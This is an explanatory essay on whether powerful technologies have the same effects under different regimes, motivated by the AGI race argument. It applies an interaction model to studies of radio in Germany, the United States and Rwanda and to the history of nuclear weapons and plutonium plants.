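# Do Powerful Technologies Have the Same Effects Under Any Regime? From Radio to AGI

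## What it means for an effect to depend on the regime

Historians and social scientists have long disputed whether a powerful technology has the same effects whoever controls it. The question also has practical consequences for governments. Some effects depend on who builds the technology and others don't, and a state that confuses the two may spend heavily to win a race that changes nothing, or ignore a race with important effects. The question matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, because some argue that one country must build it before a worse one does.

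A regime is the rules and people that decide how a state uses power, including whatever limits them. Political scientists apply the word to democracies too, although in everyday speech it suggests a dictatorship. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), who study how dictatorships end, define regimes as the basic formal and informal rules that determine which interests the leadership represents and whether those interests can constrain the dictator. Constraints matter for technology because two governments with the same equipment and similar wishes may differ only in what a court or a rival faction can stop them from doing. A regime can also outlast a government, since it stays in place when an election replaces the prime minister. If a prime minister cancels the next election, the regime changes, and the new one inherits the technology already in use.

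The developer of a technology is the state, firm or project that designs and builds it. The deployer is the state, firm or group that uses it. They are often different bodies, as when a police force buys cameras from a foreign company. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction between a "provider", which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses one under its authority. "It matters who builds it" is strictly a claim about developers, and it holds to the extent that their choices stay in the product after it changes hands. Whatever the deployer can change or decide for itself depends on who the deployer is.

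Technological determinists hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and changes society in ways people do little to choose. Proponents of social shaping hold instead that social groups and institutions decide what a technology becomes and what it does. Scholars have debated these views for decades, but we can ask whether a single effect depends on the regime without first settling the general debate.

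### The test

Suppose researchers can put a number on some outcome, such as the percentage of adults who tell a survey that they trust the government. That number breaks into four parts:

outcome = a + b·T + c·R + d·(T×R)

T is 1 where the technology is present and 0 where it is absent. R is 0 under the first regime, say an elected government, and 1 under the second, say a military junta. So a is the level of trust under the elected government without the technology, and c is the difference the junta makes when neither country has the technology. Under the elected government, the last two terms are zero, so the technology moves trust from a to a + b, an effect of b. Under the junta, it moves trust from a + c to a + b + c + d, an effect of b + d. The two effects differ by d, so the technology's effect depends on the regime if d is not zero.

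Statisticians call this formula the linear interaction model. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as the most common tool in political science for studying how the effect of one variable depends on another.

Let a be 40, b be 10 and c be 20. These numbers and the three values of d in the table are made up.

| d (invented) | Trust under the elected government, without → with the technology | Trust under the junta, without → with the technology | Effects | Verdict |
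|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 → 50 | 60 → 70 | +10 and +10 | Same effect |
| −6 | 40 → 50 | 60 → 64 | +10 and +4 | Different size |
| −20 | 40 → 50 | 60 → 50 | +10 and −10 | Opposite direction |

Comparing two countries that both have the technology gives c + d. To isolate d, one also needs to know how each regime fares without the technology. In the bottom row, the technology raised trust in one country and lowered it in the other, but because both ended at 50, someone who compared them only afterward would conclude that the regime made no difference. In the top row, the entire 20-point gap between 50 and 70 existed before the technology arrived, yet the same comparison would suggest that the technology works especially well for juntas.

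Medical statisticians make much the same three-way split when they ask whether a treatment's effect varies between groups of patients. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, distinguish a quantitative interaction, where the treatment helps every group but by different amounts, from a qualitative one, where it helps one group and is useless or harmful to another. For technologies, it seems better to count an effect that shrinks to zero as a difference in size, because its direction has not reversed and real data can seldom distinguish no effect from a small one.

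White and Elbourne also warn that whether two effects differ in size can depend on the unit. In a British trial, doctors used ultrasound on infants with suspected hip problems, hoping to spare some of them treatment. Among strongly suspected cases, 97% were treated without the scan and 68% with it. Among moderately suspected cases, 32% were treated without it and 28% with it. The two effects are far apart in percentage points, nearly 30 against about 4, but as ratios they are close enough that chance could explain the difference. A change of unit can usually turn "different size" into "same effect", and it can also do the reverse. In the top row of the table, a rise of ten points is an increase of a quarter from 40 but only a sixth from 60. "Opposite direction" is the most reliable verdict because changing the unit cannot remove a reversal, while the other two verdicts mean little unless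 the unit is stated.

Each effect is also an average over people. Liu and colleagues give a toy example in which a treatment changes the outcomes of four people in the same group by +1, −2, +4 and −2. The average effect is 0.25, much smaller than any individual's change. A technology with a small average effect under a junta may still enrich the junta's friends and ruin its critics.

### Four recurring difficulties

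**Regimes choose their technologies.** The formula gives the right b only if adoption was effectively random, at least among otherwise similar countries. A junta that buys a monitoring system because it expects riots will probably see more riots than a junta that buys nothing, and a researcher who simply compares the two will wrongly attribute the difference to the system. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers typically cannot test the assumption of random adoption outside a randomised trial. Regimes' choices can also leave part of the table empty. If every junta adopts the technology, there is no junta without it for comparison. Statistical software will still give a value for d, but it will come from the assumed shape of the formula rather than from data.

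Regimes also choose designs, whereas the formula treats T as the same everywhere. If the elected government's device lets users talk to one another and the junta's device only receives, then d reflects both how each regime used its device and how the devices differed. The best way to compare deployers is to find two regimes that bought the same equipment from the same supplier, which holds the developer fixed. That comparison does not show what a different developer would have built.

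**A technology can change the regime.** Liu and colleagues define a moderator, here R, as something that the treatment does not affect, but powerful technologies may well affect the regime. In the top row of the table, suppose that the device helps some generals to overthrow the elected government. Trust then rises from 40 to 70. The technology's effect within either regime is 10 points, and the change of regime adds c, which is another 20. An analyst who classified the country as a junta would miss those 20 points. This classification would also distort the results for elected governments, since the countries that still have one will tend to be those where the device did the least political damage. Analysts can avoid both problems by recording each country's regime as it stood before the technology arrived. The technology's effect then includes the effects of any later change of regime,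 which makes it a different quantity from b and sometimes a more important one.

**Countries copy one another.** In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented figures on marriage and descent in about 350 cultures as evidence of a general law of social development. The statistician Francis Galton objected that many of these cultures could have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor, so Tylor had far fewer than 350 independent cases. This objection, known as Galton's problem, applies just as much to modern states.

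Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how often treating nations as independent produces false findings. They generated artificial data for 236 nations in which two variables had no influence on each other but nearby nations resembled one another. A sound method should report a false link in about 5% of such data sets. With the strongest resemblance between neighbours, ordinary regression reported one in as many as 77%, and common remedies such as controlling for latitude left the rate above 50%. They then reanalysed twelve published correlations, all concerning economic development or cultural values, with better controls, and half were compatible with no association. Similarly, if a dozen juntas buy the same device from one ally, along with the same advisers, they may provide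 little more evidence than a single case.

Countries also affect each other directly. A weapon makes its owner safer or less safe depending on who else has one, and broadcasts can cross borders. The formula includes each country's own T but not its neighbours'.

Whether a technology has the same effect under different regimes depends on how broadly one describes the outcome, and better data will not settle that. Suppose an elected government and a junta each put a loudspeaker in every town square. If the outcome is that people hear the government, the effect is the same under both. The effect on whether people vote for the government depends on what the loudspeakers broadcast, whether anybody may answer back, and whether there is a meaningful election, so it could easily differ in size or reverse between the two regimes.

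Broad descriptions of an outcome favour determinism and narrow ones favour social shaping, so a writer who picks the description after seeing the results can reach either conclusion. White and Elbourne advise medical researchers to name their measure of effect before they analyse the data, and the same advice applies to choosing an outcome. How broad the outcome should be depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether loudspeakers should exist at all may care mostly that they make every government audible, but someone deciding which government should have them needs to know how they affect votes.

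### Natural experiments

A natural experiment is a situation that researchers did not create, in which exposure to something varies almost as if by chance, so that they can estimate its effect. Titiunik (2020) complains in *Natural Experiments* that usage of the term varies. Some scholars reserve it for real lotteries that somebody else runs. After the 2002 election, for example, state senators in Texas drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide who would serve two years before the next election and who would serve four, which let Titiunik study how shorter terms affect legislators' behaviour. Most researchers use the term more loosely. In 1996 Copenhagen gave four of its fifteen districts their own local administrations, and a researcher later compared turnout across the city in a referendum on the scheme. Officials had picked the four districts because they seemed representative of the city,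 not by lot.

Titiunik objects to treating natural experiments as slightly imperfect randomised experiments. In a randomised experiment, the researcher sets and knows the odds of exposure. In a natural experiment, as Titiunik defines it, an outside factor sets the odds and the researcher does not know them, so the exposed and unexposed groups may still differ in ways that matter. A natural experiment still improves on an ordinary comparison because it gives the researcher a clear line between before and after, which allows stricter tests of the assumptions, and an objective reason for thinking the groups comparable.

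With a technology, the outside factor might be a mountain that blocks a signal or a shipment that reached half the provinces a year late. Such accidents help most with the problem of choice, because the regime did not decide who went without the technology. A definite arrival date makes it easy to record what the regime was beforehand. Comparing towns within one country also removes many of the differences in law and history that complicate comparisons between countries, though towns, like countries, copy their neighbours.

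A natural experiment under one regime gives either b or b + d. Estimating d requires a second regime, and countries with different regimes usually also differ in income, language and much else. For this reason, Liu and colleagues distinguish effect modification, the finding that an effect differs between groups, from causal moderation, the claim that the feature defining the groups causes the difference. They leave causal moderation out of their guide because such features, of which regimes are a clear example, are seldom randomly assigned or possible to manipulate.

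The closest approach is to study a country whose regime changes while the technology stays where it is. The outcome then changes by c + d in towns that have the technology and by c in towns that lack it, so subtracting the second change from the first gives d. In the bottom row of the table, a coup would leave trust at 50 in the towns with the device and raise it from 40 to 60 in the towns without it, so d would be −20. The country, the language and the equipment are all held constant in this comparison. A war or a slump in the same years would still bias the estimate if it affected the two kinds of town differently.

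## Radio from the 1920s to the 1990s

Regular radio broadcasting began around 1920, and many of its early supporters expected it to educate people. John Reith, who ran the BBC in its first years, wanted to bring the best of human knowledge into as many homes as possible. Lenin, who governed a country where many people could not read, looked forward to a "newspaper without paper". The first German stations, which opened in 1923 and 1924, broadcast concerts, plays, poetry and popular lectures. In 1932 the playwright Bertolt Brecht complained that radio only sent programs to listeners, when it could have let them answer back.

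Karl Jarres, Germany's interior minister, argued in 1924 that the state should regulate radio because unscrupulous politicians could use it to sway the masses. In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, boasted at an exhibition in Berlin that "it would not have been possible for us to take power" without radio. Some historians, such as William Shirer, gave propaganda nearly as much credit as Goebbels did. Clemens Zimmermann objected in 2006 that boasts like Goebbels's had misled later historians into assuming that the propaganda worked.

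*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic attempt to measure the effect. Germany is unusually well suited to such a study because the political content of its radio changed twice in four years while most of the equipment stayed in place.

### Germany from 1928 to 1933

A 1926 regulation banned politics from German radio, and the stations carried no campaign material before the election of May 1928. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's reparations for the First World War. The elected government of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, campaigned against the referendum on the radio, and from then on the stations carried news and speeches that favoured the government. In the 1930 campaign every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists.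 The ban on the Nazis lapsed only once, in the summer of 1932, when Chancellor Franz von Papen, who wanted closer ties with them, let them speak three times.

The second change came on 30 January 1933, when President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, which gave him control of the radio. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before, but he did so 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March. Nazi officials as a group made 28 appearances in those weeks, compared with four in the previous ten years.

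Adena and colleagues collected the location, frequency and power of the German transmitters to estimate who could hear these broadcasts. They used an engineering model of how radio waves cross terrain to predict the signal strength in each of 958 districts. More households paid the monthly radio subscription where the signal was stronger, but only within a middle range. Below that range people could not hear the programmes properly, and above it a stronger signal added no listeners. The researchers fitted a curve to this pattern and used it to predict the percentage of households with a subscription from signal strength. The average predicted share across districts was about 19% in 1930 and 23% in 1933.

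The signal did not reach places at random. Broadcasters put transmitters in or near big cities, which voted differently from the countryside, and much of Germany is too flat for hills to create near-random variation in reception. Adena and colleagues therefore compared districts in the same region, adjusting for population, distance from the nearest big city, social make-up and votes in 1924, when hardly anyone owned a radio. This design is much weaker than random assignment, so the findings depend heavily on the study's checks.

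Adena and colleagues tested whether later signal strength was related to election results from 1920 to 1928, before political radio could have influenced votes. Such a relationship would suggest that districts with good reception were already politically unusual. In 120 of these placebo tests, chance alone would produce about six results significant at the 5% level and twelve at the 10% level, and they found four and ten. Signal strength had no detectable relationship with the Nazi vote in 1928.

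Another check separates the effect of the programmes from that of the transmitters. The network was growing, so by 1933 it might have reached different kinds of places than in 1930. But when the researchers held each district's signal at its 1928 level, they still found that radio reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933.

| Election | Political content of radio | Estimated effect of radio on the Nazi vote |
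|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | None detectable |
| September 1930 | For the elected government | −4.1 percentage points |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | +2.9 percentage points |

Each number is the estimated effect of one percentage point of predicted subscribers, multiplied by the average district's percentage of predicted subscribers. In 1930, the Nazi vote grew by 0.217 points less for each additional point of predicted subscribers. The average was 18.76%, and 0.217 × 18.76 is about 4.1. The Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, so without radio they would have won about 22.3%. In March 1933, the Nazi vote grew by 0.126 points more for each additional point of predicted subscribers. The average was 22.83%, and 0.126 × 22.83 is about 2.9. The Nazis won 43.9%, so if radio had stopped in January they would have won about 41.0%. The 1933 estimate is much less certain than the 1930 one, and its standard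 error implies a plausible range from almost nothing to about five and a half points.

Radio moved voters away from the Nazis while Weimar governments controlled it, and toward the Nazis once Hitler did. In the interaction formula, let T be radio, let R be 0 under Weimar control and 1 under Hitler's, and let the outcome be the change in the Nazi vote since the previous election. Then radio's effect is −4.1 under Weimar control (b) and +2.9 under Hitler's (b + d), so d is 7.0.

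Radio may have had almost no net effect on the Nazi vote by March 1933. The estimate for that election measures only the change since November 1932, and by that November listeners had already heard more than three years of pro-government programmes. If the effect of those programmes lasted, the combined effect is −4.1 + 2.9 = −1.2. The Nazis might therefore have won about one percentage point more in a Germany that had never had radio, a difference too small for these data to distinguish from zero. Adena and colleagues similarly conclude that a month of Nazi broadcasting undid the effect of the previous four years of broadcasts. If the outcome is the vote share itself, and the comparison is with a Germany that never had radio, the verdict is therefore "different size".

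Other outcomes fit the reversal. Better reception reduced support for the 1929 referendum. It had no clear effect on how many people joined the Nazi party in 1932 or on harassment of Jews between 1929 and 1932, but it increased both once Hitler controlled the stations.

The dates alone disprove Goebbels's claim about taking power. Hindenburg appointed Hitler after a campaign in which no Nazi had spoken on the radio and the party's vote had fallen from 37.3% to 33.1%. Hitler gained control of the radio by becoming chancellor. Radio may have mattered more to his next step, winning a majority in March 1933. His nationalist partner, the DNVP, won about 8% in that election, which gave the coalition just under 52%. Without the 2.9 points, and with the partner's share unchanged, it would have had about 49%. But Hitler's government had also arrested the Communist leaders and suspended most civil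 liberties, so it might well have survived without a majority.

The elected government's broadcasts seem to have been more persuasive than the Nazis'. If each subscription represented four voters, radio changed the behaviour of about 37% of its audience in 1930 and about 10% in 1933. Adena and colleagues warn against reading much into the gap. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a set. It is also easier to dissuade people from voting for a party than to persuade them to vote for it, because dissuasion succeeds even if they just stay at home.

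### Radio under the dictatorship

After Hitler abolished real elections, votes could no longer measure support for the Nazis, so Adena and colleagues looked at how ordinary Germans treated Jews. They counted the antisemitic letters that each city's residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the Jews deported from the city before 1942. Until then, most deportations began with a denunciation by a neighbour. An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength, a fairly large but ordinary difference between cities, raised deportations by 21% and letters by 22%. It had no significant effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which the party itself organised. This evidence is weaker than the election results because radio stayed pro-Nazi throughout these years, so the researchers could only compare cities.

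Whether Nazi radio increased or reduced persecution depended on a city's history. In many German cities, people massacred their Jewish neighbours during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In those cities, radio increased deportations and letters by several times the average amount. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no massacre, better reception reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who heard claims they knew to be false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews. The broadcasts must have changed at least some listeners' minds, in one direction or the other, because merely informing people that they could persecute Jews with impunity should not have reduced denunciations anywhere.

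These cities all had the same regime and the same programmes, so the direction of the effect here depended on the audience. Zimmermann's scepticism looks right for cities where few people were receptive to the message, but much less so for the others.

### Receivers and transmitters

Regimes also shaped the radio set itself. On Goebbels's orders, German manufacturers mass-produced a cheap set called the Volksempfänger, or "people's receiver", which went on sale in August 1933 for 76 Reichsmarks. The government exempted more people from the subscription fee, and local party branches organised group listening. The share of German households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65% by 1938. The Volksempfänger worked best with nearby stations, but its owners could tune in to foreign ones, especially at night, so the regime prosecuted people who did. In villages and towns, the party's "wireless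 wardens" helped install communal sets and reported illegal listening.

Soviet engineers built equipment that restricted what people could hear. Most Soviet listeners of the 1930s and 1940s had a wired loudspeaker with a volume control but no tuner, which played only what the local relay station sent. Wired speakers were cheap, which mattered in a poor country, and they made it unnecessary to police what people listened to. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government ordered citizens to hand in their ordinary radios but let them keep the wired speakers.

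German and Soviet radio differed in both regime and device, so comparing them would not separate the effects of one from the other. The German reversal of 1933 avoids this problem because the device stayed the same. The Volksempfänger did not reach the shops until five months after the March election, so listeners heard Hitler's campaign speeches on the same sets that had carried Hindenburg's speeches against him a year earlier.

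Hitler was running a daily radio campaign by 1 February, two days after his appointment. He could move so fast because democratic governments had already concentrated control of radio. The post office and private investors had set up nine regional companies, which at first chose their own programmes. Within months a single agency, Dradag, was producing all their political news. Jarres and his colleagues then had the state take a majority stake in Dradag and obliged its editors to follow the official line. In the second half of 1932 Papen's government put the regional companies under the interior ministry and made every station carry a daily "Government Hour" in which ministers could promote their policies.

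The chancellorship gave Hitler control of every radio station, so he did not need to buy or seize any. He took until the autumn to replace unreliable staff and complete that control, but before then he could already fill the schedule with speeches and keep the opposition off the air. Newspapers, by contrast, had many owners, and the Nazis had to shut down the independent ones.

Each of these Weimar measures had a respectable purpose, and the most important one, keeping the Nazis off the air, seems to have worked. Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech help the media to protect a young democracy, and the estimate for 1930 supports them. But whoever held office controlled the restrictions, so when an extremist took office he inherited the power to decide who could speak. Central control makes any technology easy to capture, because anyone who wins or seizes one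 office gets the equipment, staff and audience together. Many independent stations would have given the Weimar government a weaker defence against Hitler, but would also have left him less to inherit. People who design such systems rarely expect an extremist to reach the top, yet which arrangement is safer depends on how likely that is.

### Relief money in the United States

In the same years, American politicians had to share the airwaves. Private networks carried the news, and the two main parties spent nearly $5 million on radio in the 1932 presidential campaign. By 1937, 70% of Americans said they depended on radio for their daily news. In *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, Strömberg (1999) asked whether radio listeners received more government spending.

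Strömberg studied the Federal Emergency Relief Act, which distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and at its peak supported about 16% of Americans. The federal government made grants to the states, and governors divided the money among their counties. Radio ownership ranged from 5% of households in Mississippi to 63% in New Jersey. Across roughly 3,000 counties, each additional percentage point of households with a radio brought 0.62% more relief spending, after adjustment for income, unemployment, education, race and other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in radio ownership brought 11% more. He reported the same main finding in the published article, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004).

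His explanation is that governors have little reason to help voters who will never hear about it. Before radio, a politician who promised money to farmers might have won few votes, since many farmers had no daily newspaper. With radio, the politician could tell them about the promise directly and later claim the credit. Most of the effect, 0.55 of the 0.62%, came about this way. The rest arose because people with radios voted more often, which gave politicians more reason to please them. Governors spent about 2% less for each additional percentage point of residents who could not read.

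This design is weaker than the German one because radio ownership was not random. Counties with many radios may also have had better organised voters, and Strömberg could adjust only for what he could measure. But governors gave wealthier counties less, other things being equal, which does not fit the most obvious rival explanation, that rich counties had both more radios and more influence.

Strömberg's data include no dictatorships, so they give a value for b but not for d, though his mechanism suggests what d would look like. Radio helped listeners because governors needed their votes and rivals could also go on the air. A ruler who cannot lose an election has much less reason to spend more on people because they listen to the radio.

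### Rwanda under two governments

In April 1994 attackers shot down the plane of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. In about 100 days soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed between half a million and a million people. RTLM, a popular radio station that Hutu extremists had founded the year before, urged listeners to take part. It called Tutsis cockroaches and made clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing them.

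In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. Rwanda is hillier than Germany, and whether a ridge blocks a village's reception from a distant transmitter is nearly random. He therefore compared villages in the same commune, a small administrative area, that differed in reception. He measured violence by how many people local courts later prosecuted: about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly with militias, and 432,000 for violence as individuals.

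Full RTLM coverage of a village raised the number of people prosecuted by 62–69% compared with no coverage. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the national effect was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station. RTLM drew in about 6,000 militia members through reception in their own villages and another 16,000 through reception in nearby villages, perhaps because listeners there recruited others.

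He also tested the government's own station, Radio Rwanda, which had broadcast some propaganda against Tutsis but nothing as extreme. Its reception had no significant effect on violence. This matches the German finding for 1928, when radio without political content did not affect the Nazi vote. In both countries, reception seems to have mattered only when somebody used the station to push a political message hard.

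Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, doubts the estimate. He mainly objects that reception is a poor guide to who listened. According to the signal model, only about a fifth of Rwandans lived where they could receive RTLM, yet a third of households owned a radio. People probably carried their sets to fields on the hillsides, where reception was better, or gathered at places that had a signal. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop and then told everyone what he had heard. Danning also used the statistical model to predict which of two villages had more violence, and it was right 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without them.

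Earlier research gives him some support. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them in person. Straus also pointed out that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed the same reception data by commune instead of by village and found no significant link between reception and the number of killings.

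These objections make the 10% figure less certain, but they do not show that it is too high. If people listened in places where the model predicts no signal, and these places were scattered roughly at random, the villages "without" radio had some exposure too, and the comparison would understate the effect. Danning does raise the possibility of a systematic error, since the terrain could influence both the predicted signal and where families chose to live. His prediction test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cause of a tenth of the violence could easily be too weak to improve a guess about which of two villages had more. Danning accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect, if only because RTLM sometimes told killers where to find particular people.

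In July 1994 the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a Tutsi-led rebel army, defeated the government and ended the genocide. The new rulers, above all the future president Paul Kagame, used Radio Rwanda to persuade people to think of themselves as Rwandans rather than as Hutus or Tutsis. Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, tested the effect on 438 people in 52 villages, again comparing those who had reception with those whose signal was blocked by hills.

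The researchers could not ask subjects whether they were Hutu or Tutsi, because the government typically forbids it. Instead they asked who was eligible for a fund for genocide survivors, which in practice means Tutsis. In one test, subjects saw pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men, each with a statement, and later tried to remember who had said what. People who mentally sort others by ethnicity tend to confuse one Hutu with another rather than with a Tutsi. Subjects in villages with radio reception were 10–13 percentage points less likely to sort people by ethnicity. They were also 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose partners from the other group for a joint task. In a private game in which players decide how much money to entrust to a stranger, they offered members of the other group 47% more.

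People may have been pretending to trust each other, because Kagame's government is repressive. Rwandans can go to prison for "genocide ideology", a very broadly defined crime, and informants watch for signs of ethnic hostility. Blouin and Mukand therefore had some subjects play the trust game in public. Public offers were over 25% higher than private ones where people could not receive Radio Rwanda, which suggests that some were pretending. The two were about the same where people could receive it. This is good evidence that the broadcasts changed some private attitudes, although 52 villages is a small sample and subjects in the "private" game still had to trust the researchers.

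Broadly, Rwandan radio had opposite effects on relations between Hutus and Tutsis under the two governments. We can't calculate d, because the outcomes measured were different (prosecutions and trust) and so were the stations (RTLM and Radio Rwanda). Radio Rwanda alone offers a closer comparison, since Yanagizawa-Drott believes that its transmitters stayed in the same places after the genocide. Its reception had no measurable effect on the violence under the old government but made people more trusting under the new one. New programmes on much the same equipment seem to have been enough to change radio's effect, although the new government also relied on laws and informants.

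### The transmitter as a prize

Radio let one voice reach a great many homes at once, at almost no extra cost per listener, and in every country considered here, whoever governed, people who wanted power tried to control or use it in the ways their regime allowed. American parties bought airtime from the networks, and Weimar ministers rationed it. In Rwanda, as Danning recounts, the founders of RTLM had close connections to senior officials and used many of Radio Rwanda's staff and much of its equipment. RTLM stayed on the air until the rebels took power in July 1994. The rebels kept Radio Rwanda for themselves, and for years afterwards it was the only station in the country.

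## Nuclear weapons and reactors from 1939 to 2011

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Within months, physicists in several countries saw that it might make an enormously powerful bomb possible. Many were refugees from Hitler and feared he would get one first. The German government alarmed them in April 1939 by starting a uranium research programme and banning uranium exports, according to *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014). That August, Albert Einstein signed a warning letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write.

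### The race against Germany

Scientists who argued for an Allied bomb made the first modern race argument, that a state should build a dangerous technology quickly because a worse state will otherwise have it first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, agonised for months until Germany's rapid conquest of Poland convinced him, as he recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989. He thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

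In June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Americans did not know this. Leading scientists told Roosevelt that Germany might be two years ahead, and the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, grew to 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944.

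A team of scientists and soldiers called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far the Germans had got toward a bomb. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and lagged far behind even in reactor research. Rotblat said he had heard the news in October from James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists on the project. His interviewer questioned the date, but Rotblat was certain of it because the news made him decide to leave.

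Rotblat already had doubts. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that the remark betrayed an ally. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

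According to Rotblat, those who stayed most often said they wanted to find out whether the theory worked. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues of a history of American atomic intelligence, Timothy McDonnell notes that work went on at full speed after Alsos reported, but the government's rationale changed from Germany to the possibility that the Soviet Union would become an enemy. Another contributor, Joshua Rovner, adds that Groves and other officials had repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no serious programme. Rovner finds this understandable, since overestimating Hitler's progress did little harm and underestimating it could have been disastrous.

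The scientists were right about Hitler's regime, but the case for racing him also depended on what his laboratories were doing, and from June 1942 they were wrong about that. The Bulletin article accepts that they had good reason to press ahead in 1942 on what they knew, but argues that better intelligence could have freed resources for other weapons and delayed the nuclear age. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, and Stalin tested a bomb in August 1949, nearly two years before American intelligence thought he could. Fission was public knowledge, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the effort to stop Hitler from having the only one probably gave Stalin a bomb sooner. The only state that has used nuclear weapons in war is a democracy, though no other state had any at the time.

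### Orwell's rule

Some people expected the bomb to have much the same political consequences whoever owned it. In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, the novelist George Orwell argued that the important question was how hard the bomb was to make. He thought despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or complex, because only strong states can afford it, while a cheap and simple weapon "gives claws to the weak". In his view, the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible, whereas tanks and bombers favoured governments. Since only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, Orwell expected two or three super-states to divide the world, tacitly agree not to bomb one another, and rule everyone else without fear of revolt. The philosopher Langdon Winner later claimed that controlling the bomb requires a rigid hierarchy.

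Orwell's rule describes a technology changing the regime. His essay correctly predicted that there would be very few great powers and that they would avoid using the bomb on each other. He also expected oligarchies to rule all of them, but at least five of the nine states that now have nuclear weapons hold competitive elections. He thought the outlook for subject peoples was hopeless, but most colonies became independent within a few decades. Algeria, for example, became independent from France in 1962, two years after France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert.

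The word "dominant" is probably the problem. The bomb dominates war between great powers, but a government can't use it to break a strike or hold a province it wants to keep, and rifles and police still matter more for those purposes.

### Plutonium towns

In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown compares the towns that served the superpowers' first big plutonium plants. Richland, in Washington State, is near the Hanford plant, whose first reactor started in 1944. Ozersk, in the southern Urals, is beside the Mayak plant, whose first reactor started in 1948.

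Both governments needed thousands of skilled people to do dangerous work and keep it secret, so they offered them good pay, cheap housing, well-stocked shops and excellent schools in towns reserved for approved residents. Security officers watched the residents, who had little say in how either town was run. The American government owned Richland outright until 1958. People who lived elsewhere did much of the dirtiest work, including temporary labourers in America and prisoners and conscripts in the Soviet Union. Brown argues that people in both towns gave up political rights and control over what happened to their bodies in return for comfort and security.

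By her estimate, each plant released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity into its surroundings over four decades. Hanford put about 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, mostly in its first few years. In December 1949, without warning the people downwind, its managers deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies in a single night, partly to learn how to detect Soviet plants from a distance.

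Conditions around Mayak were worse. From 1949 to 1956 the plant poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. In September 1957 the cooling failed in a tank of waste, which overheated and exploded, and the government moved some 10,000 people off the contaminated land. Soviet doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than a thousand of Mayak's workers, and Hanford had nothing comparable. Plutonium production contaminated land and people under both regimes, but it did more harm to people under the Soviet one.

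Secrecy lasted about as long in both countries. The American government disclosed the deliberate release of 1949 in 1986, 37 years later, and the Soviet government admitted the explosion of 1957 in 1989, 32 years later. The CIA had learned of that explosion by about 1960 but also kept it secret until a Freedom of Information Act request forced it to release its files in 1977.

The test sites have a similar history. The United States exploded 928 nuclear devices in Nevada between 1951 and 1992, 100 of them above ground. The Soviet Union exploded 456 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan between 1949 and 1989, 116 of them above ground. American officials avoided testing when the wind blew toward Las Vegas or Los Angeles, so fallout often landed on small towns in Utah. They assured the residents of these towns that there was no danger. Soviet officials opened a clinic near Semipalatinsk in 1957 to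 study the effects of fallout, and disguised it as a centre for brucellosis, a disease of livestock.

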